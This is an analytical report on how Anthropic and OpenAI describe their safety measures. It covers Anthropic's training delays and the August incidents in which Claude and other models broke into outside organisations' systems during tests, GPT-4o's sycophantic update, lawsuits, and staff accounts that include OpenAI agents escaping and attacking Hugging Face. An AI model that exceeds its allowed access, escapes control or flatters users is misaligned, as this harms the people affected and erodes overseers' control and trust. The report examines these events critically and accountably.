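In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and democratic governments, and cooperation with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, Alberto reports, but President Trump refused a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins".

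The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds a list of measures Anthropic was already taking alone. Amodei calls them first steps towards a law he wants Congress to pass. They include starting pretraining late and holding back general release until misuse classifiers improve. According to Scripps News, Amodei also reports that models launched late inside the company, so staff as well as customers have had to wait for them.

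Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring before it decided to move more than 100 others. Mathur adds that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is difficult to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and it partly reflects how thoroughly Anthropic searched for them.

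As the last step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first move towards a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei suggests that the law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

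During the delay, Anthropic still sells its current models, and its researchers can keep developing methods for the next one. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

### The same delay in the prospectus

The table compares the essay with the prospectus, as NDTV, Tech Trenches and Yeni Safak quote or describe it.

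| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| What moved | Pretraining of a new "frontier" base model | Pretraining of "our next model" |
| When Anthropic decided | "recently" | "recently" |
| Length | "for more than a month" | "at least six weeks, from November to January" |
| Reason | Protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft | Protecting model weights and improving alignment |
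| Cost | Safety measures "could slow our capability gains" and delay revenue | "very substantial" in a close race |
| Condition for starting | None reported | Enough progress on safety by January |

Tech Trenches treats the two passages as accounts of one delay. This is probably right, because the stage of training, the main reason and the length all match. But if so, Anthropic had not yet stopped anything when it filed the prospectus, because the delay did not start until November. The Reuters story that NDTV carried, which opens by saying that Anthropic had "paused training" for more than a month, would then be wrong. Alternatively, Anthropic had already completed an earlier delay by October. In that case it gave up more time than Amodei claimed on 30 November, and he would have had good reason to mention it.

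Going by the dates in the essay, 20 November is six weeks before 1 January, so if Anthropic had planned to start earlier in November, the delay is longer than six weeks. If it had planned to start later, the delay had lasted at most ten days when Amodei announced it.

The biggest difference is that alignment appears only in the essay. Theft protection is easy to explain to investors because the weights are the company's most valuable property. It is more awkward to tell them that the next model needs better alignment before training can begin. thezvi noticed the same tendency throughout the prospectus, and thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Even if both accounts are true, someone who read only the prospectus would take the delay for a security project.

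Anthropic also described the competitive effects of safety measures differently to investors and to the public. It told investors that these measures could put it behind "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports a related warning in the revised prospectus that any failure to keep developing the most capable models could harm the business. In his essay, Amodei presents the same loss of time as proof of good faith. Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

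Anthropic's statements to investors and to the public are also in tension over research automation. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Five weeks later, Amodei asked for a limit on how fast that process can go. The two positions can be reconciled, because he wants to prohibit only the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Even so, a 60-to-90-day wait would slow the plan Anthropic described to investors.

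thezvi also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. Yet the same document disclosed a delay that no rival had agreed to match. Perhaps Anthropic did not regard a delay of this size as pacing until it wrote the essay.

### How much the legal risk proves

Investors who sue over a false prospectus do not have to prove intent. They can sue Anthropic, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, though the directors and banks are not liable if they can show that they took reasonable care to check the document. Several sets of lawyers therefore had a reason to ask whether the delay was real. The banks have no such liability for an essay on the chief executive's website.

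Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose the delay, whether or not it wanted publicity. US courts have found companies' warnings misleading when they described something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic was warning that safety measures could slow it down, so it was legally safer to say that they already had.

But these rules deter a company from hiding a delay much more than from exaggerating one. Investors who sue over a prospectus can recover only the losses that the falsehood caused. If Anthropic had invented the delay, its next model would be coming sooner than it said, and revealing that might not lower the share price. A wilful falsehood would still be a crime, and it would be a strange risk to take for one sentence in a very long list. The criminal risk is a good reason to believe that Anthropic delayed something, but it doesn't confirm the exact dates,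 which appear only in the essay.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, writing that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The six-week delay is 46% of a three-month lead and 23% of a six-month lead. Yeni Safak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, and six weeks is about a third of that.

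These fractions assume that Anthropic makes no progress while it waits. But researchers test ideas for a large run on much smaller models, and they can keep doing so until January. They can also apply more reinforcement learning to models that are already pretrained. The January run can then start with better data and methods than the November run would have had, so Anthropic should recover some of the lost time. It will recover less if the people it has moved to safety work include those who would have done this research.

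Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, CNA reports, so delaying the run doesn't save that money. But it can use the capacity for experiments or for paying customers, and it was short of capacity earlier in the year. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, says OpenAI had to slow down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI may hardly have changed.

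The hold on general release could cost Anthropic more, and sooner. The company gets most of its revenue from new models, so it is already losing sales if it cannot sell a finished one widely.

The delay could be expensive for Anthropic and still do little for anyone else's safety. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (5% to 7% of the delay), though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the delay.

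Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would cause a much longer delay, provided that it stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Its effect is larger because it applies to each new frontier model, whereas the late start to pretraining happens only once. The 60-to-90-day version that Amodei wants in law would postpone the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

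### What outsiders can see, and how they judge it

Outsiders cannot check the original November date, but Anthropic publicly released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. The releases don't contradict the essay, because Anthropic must have finished pretraining those models well before. But they gave the company new products to sell while the training run was delayed. The gap between the prospectus and the essay may simply reflect securities rules, which limit how a company can promote itself while it is selling shares.

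Tech Trenches' best argument concerns the end of the delay. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough, and Amodei says only that the new standard is higher than the old one. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company met the standard or ran out of patience. The blog also points out that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety research during the 14-day wait, and that Amodei does not promise to publish a log of which jobs used the new model. A sentence in the essay supports this complaint: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

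The same commentary reports a third version of Anthropic's position, written for Congress. In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that the company had been promoting. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the November essay, Amodei wants a regulator that can block even internal training and wants states to be free to go further in most areas.

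Tech Trenches treats the leaked draft as the better guide to what Anthropic wants. But the draft may have been the most that Anthropic thought Congress would pass, and soon after the leak an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the draft's language on state rules. Anthropic's lobbying in the next Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than either text. No bill yet includes Amodei's speed limit, and it has no sponsor.

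Others find the steps convincing because Anthropic gave something up to take them. RogerDearnaley points to the researchers moved off capabilities work, and defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped and nothing else changed, the chance would fall by 20 points. But if Anthropic's presence in the race makes everyone hurry, its departure might raise the chance of AI going well when a rival builds it, and stopping would be right if that chance rose above 80%.

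In his commentary on the essay, thezvi makes roughly this objection. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's good practices because they have to compete with it for staff and customers. thezvi replies that Anthropic's lead also makes its rivals race faster towards superintelligence, and that its standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". He accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when this is to its own disadvantage.

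Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction and supports several of its proposals, including the waiting period, which he would make longer. But he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. His disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. A six-week delay is a useful contribution if a year or two of careful work is enough, but if the work takes many years, a company could repeat the November delay every year and still be moving far too fast.

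### The August pauses

Anthropic's earlier stops had a more obvious cause. According to KTVU, the company announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests, and staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had responded by halting outside tests of its models' hacking ability and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

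Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, that pretraining researchers took on safeguard and security work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. The 150 engineers were about 3% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. Some of the researchers may be among the "dozens" that Amodei counted in November, so adding the two announcements together could count some people twice.

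The product freeze is the easiest part to check, because customers can see whether new features appear. Anthropic described the pause in training environments as temporary. It is less clear when the hacking tests resumed, because the Reuters account of the prospectus, eight weeks after the post, lists their suspension but mentions no restart. Anthropic suspended only certain tests, so it could have used the others to assess Mythos 5.2 before releasing it in November, but readers of its safety reports would need to check which tests it left out.

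The prospectus also gave more detail about the failures. An error had left a test environment, run with an outside partner, connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. Reuters called these failures previously undisclosed. The filing does not name the organisations, so it is unclear how far they overlap with the three Anthropic reported in July.

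These incidents are relevant to Amodei's statement that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the November delay. He may mean that nothing new had happened. But he linked to the August post when he named loss of control among the risks of AI in his September essay, and alignment was one of his two reasons for waiting until January. Anthropic may well have raised its standard because of the break-ins, even if none of them directly caused the delay.

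## Consumer chatbots: changes presented as protecting or benefiting users

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI can measure how they react when it changes. In 2025 the company used such measurements to justify an update that turned out to flatter people, and later to claim that it had made ChatGPT safer for people in distress. The measurements behind the update showed only that people liked it, and some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings before the launch. Outside tests partly support the safety claim.

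### The flattery update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures, called reward signals. These include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

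For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

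*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision to launch the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

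The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand. One member said the team thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI launched HH anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April. Altman announced on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it described the launch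 as "the wrong call" and acknowledged that it had chosen the positive signals from users over the doubts of its expert testers, who "were hinting at something important".

### A missed warning or an overruled one

OpenAI and its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, though some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did this before the launch, as the article implies, OpenAI's public admission understated the warning. The channel's creation date would show which account is right.

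Sycophancy was a known danger, although a vague feeling is a weak reason to hold back an update that people like. A researcher had described sycophancy in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI was studying related problems but had no test for sycophancy in its launch process.

The A/B test could not fill this gap, because flattery counted as a success whenever it pleased the user. A larger test would have given a more precise result, but it still would not have measured whether the update was good for users.

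The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI told users they now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses", which was a late-March version known internally as GG. After the April launch, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app only on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

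After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was its testers' judgement. The promise directly addresses what went wrong in April. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI was keeping it if the company published a list of the updates it had held back for this reason.

### GPT-4o's launch and the Raine lawsuit

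The lawsuits against OpenAI concern events going back to GPT-4o's original launch. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *Complaint* (2025) makes seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite clear safety problems, and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that it did so "to try to win the AI race". According to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, they expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, one of its top researchers, quit over it. That evidence was still to be submitted, and Sutskever may have had several reasons for leaving. In a related suit, lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project allege that OpenAI bypassed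 meaningful safety testing of GPT-4o. No court has found any of these allegations to be true.

OpenAI's own statements support a narrower criticism, that its safety tests did not measure how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, so more time for testing would have done little about that harm. Its May 2025 post says that the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked how models answered questions about suicide and health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a voice feature from May 2024, the month GPT-4o launched, prompted OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's emotional effects on users.

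Some OpenAI staff had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020, the company Replika was using OpenAI's technology for an app that let people create chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She now says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

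OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, saying that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also argued that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms of service, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg.

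The number of referrals does not show how the rest of the conversations went. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged Adam from telling his family what he intended. The chat logs, which are under seal, could contain both. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* adds that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content. These admissions make the claim of defective design more plausible, but they do not establish what caused Adam's death.

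On 3 February 2026, a Superior Court of California judge grouped the case with 11 other suits over ChatGPT and froze all twelve until a trial judge was assigned (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. During the freeze, the families could not ask the court to make OpenAI hand over documents, including its internal records from 2024, which are the best evidence of how it tested GPT-4o. The families' claims were still undecided on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

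Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The complaints therefore amount to one set of allegations rather than eight independent investigations.

### How many people, and how much safer

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress and claimed that an update to GPT-5 had greatly improved ChatGPT's answers to them. The table gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the total at the time.

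| | Possible psychosis or mania | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in undesired answers in recent real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians on hard cases | 39% | 52% | 42% |
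| Acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

Some people belong in more than one column, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. The numbers also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been in distress even if they hadn't used it.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and searched a sample of conversations for them. It estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Signs this rare are very hard to count. A detection system that wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary messages would produce the same figure even if no user were ill. The system could also miss people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

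Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk. Studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, and these people are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot that constantly agrees with them. That range is about 100 times OpenAI's figure, but it covers people who might become ill, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs in a given week.

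The claimed improvement is harder to interpret than the number of people, because OpenAI published the percentage by which bad answers fell in real use but not how common they were before or after. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning used to get a bad answer, a 65% fall would leave 42,000 people a week getting one. If the earlier rate was one in a hundred, the number would be 4,200. An absolute rate, published regularly and measured the same way each time, would be much more informative.

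The automated results probably overstate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were not yet answering well. If two equally good models each failed one question in ten at random, and a company kept only the questions the first had failed, the second would pass about 90% of them. OpenAI's models presumably do not fail at random, so some of the gain is probably real, but the choice of cases favours the newer model.

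The clinicians' judgements are more convincing, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They compared more than 1,800 answers and found smaller improvements than the automated tests did, even though they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. An automated score of 92% therefore means that the answers matched OpenAI's guide, but it doesn't show that nine in ten psychiatrists would approve of them.

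### What outside tests found

Outside researchers confirmed part of the improvement. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to a person's symptoms rather than just recommending a hotline. A lab at MIT that had worked with OpenAI before also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, but still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

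Vasan found one serious weakness in GPT-5, which could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. This matters because the families who are suing describe months of conversation. OpenAI had claimed that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations. The two findings may concern different versions of GPT-5 or use different definitions of failure, since OpenAI's figure came from test conversations it wrote and scored itself.

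OpenAI later added what it calls safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked everyday answers with and without them. This suggests that the feature doesn't make ChatGPT worse for ordinary users. It is also another example of how little user preference can reveal about safety, since those results alone would have given OpenAI no reason to add the feature.

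A more recent outside test was much less favourable. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for users aged 13 to 18, an "unacceptable risk". The institute tried more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and in 25% of cases the chatbot did not suggest a hotline, a professional or any other source of help. The 25% figure comes from a lawsuit Oregon filed in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). As the plaintiff, Oregon has an incentive to choose the worst result.

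The institute's results do not show that ChatGPT became less safe after 2025. The institute tested a different product, and it checked whether the chatbot offered any source of help, while Vasan had praised GPT-5 for doing more than name a hotline. A model could improve on her measure and get worse on the institute's. But ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to be more protective, and directing a teenager in crisis to someone who can help is one of the simplest things it could do. Oregon argues that OpenAI launched it to push further into the youth market. OpenAI could have wanted both young customers and better protection for them, and the test results are a better guide than its motives to whether it achieved that protection.

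### A friendlier ChatGPT and sexual content for adults

OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, sent an urgent message to all employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users before the end of the year.

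That month, Altman gave the public a different reason for making ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations.

The two reasons are compatible, since a company under pressure may be quick to lift a restriction it thinks it no longer needs. But the public reason depended on how well the safeguards worked, and Altman gave it about two weeks before OpenAI published its figures, though he may have already seen them. The figures show only that the model gave fewer bad answers by OpenAI's own measures, and Vasan's team had just found that it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. "Mitigate" is a fair word if it means "reduce", but many readers would have taken it to mean OpenAI had solved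 the problem.

OpenAI had even less evidence about sexual content. It announced the plan before hearing from a new council of outside experts, which it said it would ask how erotica might affect users' well-being. Its work with Replika had also given it a reason for caution. When that app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their chatbot companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees had argued at the time that adults should be free to do as they liked. That is a serious argument for users' freedom, but it doesn't show that the product would benefit them.

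### What users choose and what helps them

OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI's own research with MIT gives a reason to doubt this assumption for ChatGPT, though it is reasonable for most products. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so the result does not prove that heavy use harms anyone. Still, OpenAI cannot treat a rise in use as proof that people are better off.

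The claims that held up best in 2025 were about specific answers, such as whether GPT-5 recognised signs of an eating disorder and gave suitable advice. Outsiders could test those answers, and their tests found an improvement in short conversations. The claim that HH had a better personality relied on what users liked and how often they came back, and it failed within days. The case for a friendlier ChatGPT in October again relied on what users wanted, along with a safety claim that the published data only partly supported.

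OpenAI could test a change to its chatbot's personality properly before releasing it to everyone. It could give the new version to some volunteers, chosen at random, keep the others on the old one, and have independent clinicians assess both groups' sleep, mood and contact with other people over several months. This would take much longer than an ordinary A/B test, and a company trying to gain 5% more daily users by the end of the year would be reluctant to wait for the results.

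## What staff who object or resign have said, and how far it can be checked

Few staff objections to how AI companies handle danger are simple to check. In one exception, the creation date of a chat channel could show whether OpenAI's staff were discussing flattery before the April 2025 update. Some objectors describe events that must have left records, such as a refused request for computer chips. Others give a professional opinion of how their employer works, or predict a catastrophe. All of them may be sincere, but claims about events are much easier to check than predictions.

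### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. Ten months later Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his general complaint about the company in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike also complained more specifically that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

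Four days after that report, Kahn (2024) published accounts from six people who knew the team's work in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All six said the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

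Allocation records could show how much computing power the team got, but OpenAI's promise of 20% was vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. On an even schedule, only about 4% would have been due by May 2024. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. The promise covered only the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the total.

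These loopholes give OpenAI a weak technical defence. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year into a four-year programme, after refusing requests that would have helped it keep its promise. In the reply that Kahn quotes, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote about improving safety work but gave no figure.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing of the shortage. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. This difference makes their agreement on the main point more convincing, because people who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have settled the timing too.

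*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) is about the extra computing that OpenAI's new monitoring needs. That computing is separate from the company's promise and does not show that the company eventually kept it.

### Warnings about security

In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters story in which five people said staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. They said the company kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain the model weights. Those measures would limit what a thief could take, but the reply doesn't contradict the claim that too many people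 could see details of projects they weren't working on.

Two break-ins support the staff's account. In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the shared code store. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only chat channels open to the whole company, but that means staff had been discussing those details where every employee could read them.

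Three of the sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test models. OpenAI answered that it "now" conducts regular reviews, which leaves open when they began. The sources were worried about intrusion by outsiders and did not predict the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's own agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. Regular reviews might still have found weaknesses of both kinds.

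The reasons OpenAI did not do more are harder to establish. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026. That was a large step, but it came a month after the Hugging Face attack and years after the first warnings, and this timing fits the staff's explanation better than the company's.

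Internal documents could show what a company's leaders knew about staff concerns. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members, and three people told Reuters about it. The board's minutes from the following months would show whether the board acted on the memo.

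### Testimony under oath

Former employees also gave evidence in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an early investor, claimed that the company had betrayed its non-profit origins. The employees spoke under oath, and the other side's lawyers could question them.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Messages from the company's lawyers could confirm or refute her account. Murati now runs another AI company and might benefit from damage to OpenAI, but lying under oath would have put her at risk of a perjury charge.

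Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that OpenAI dissolved her team, AGI Readiness, at the end of 2024. She left because she saw no other job there in which she could do the same kind of work. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also learned at that time that the Superalignment team would be disbanded, but Kahn had already reported the end of that team in May. Either the newspaper or Campbell, who could have misremembered even under oath, seems to have confused two events.

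### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for about three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Mint quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

NDTV Profit reports that he mainly criticized iterative deployment. He argued that occasional failures are inevitable under this method because it depends on them. Each failure can do more damage as models become more capable, so a method that was tolerable for a chatbot that wrote bad poems may be intolerable for agents that can break into computer networks.

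The conclusion depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the possible damage grows. If each year better safeguards halved the number of failures but the average failure became three times as harmful, total harm would rise by 50% a year. If the average failure became only one and a half times as harmful, total harm would fall by 25% a year. Nobody has good measurements of either rate. Robinson's argument is strongest for failures that cannot be undone, because a company could not apply lessons from a disaster that killed everyone.

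Robinson wants companies to learn from people who run nuclear plants and airports. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes his aim that "no single machine failure or human error would result in tragedy". OpenAI fell short of this standard in September, when its automatic shutdown failed. But the comparison only partly supports Robinson. Flying became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave far better than anyone can predict what a new model will do. Robinson seems to recognise this difference, because he also asks for new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wants it before they become much more capable.

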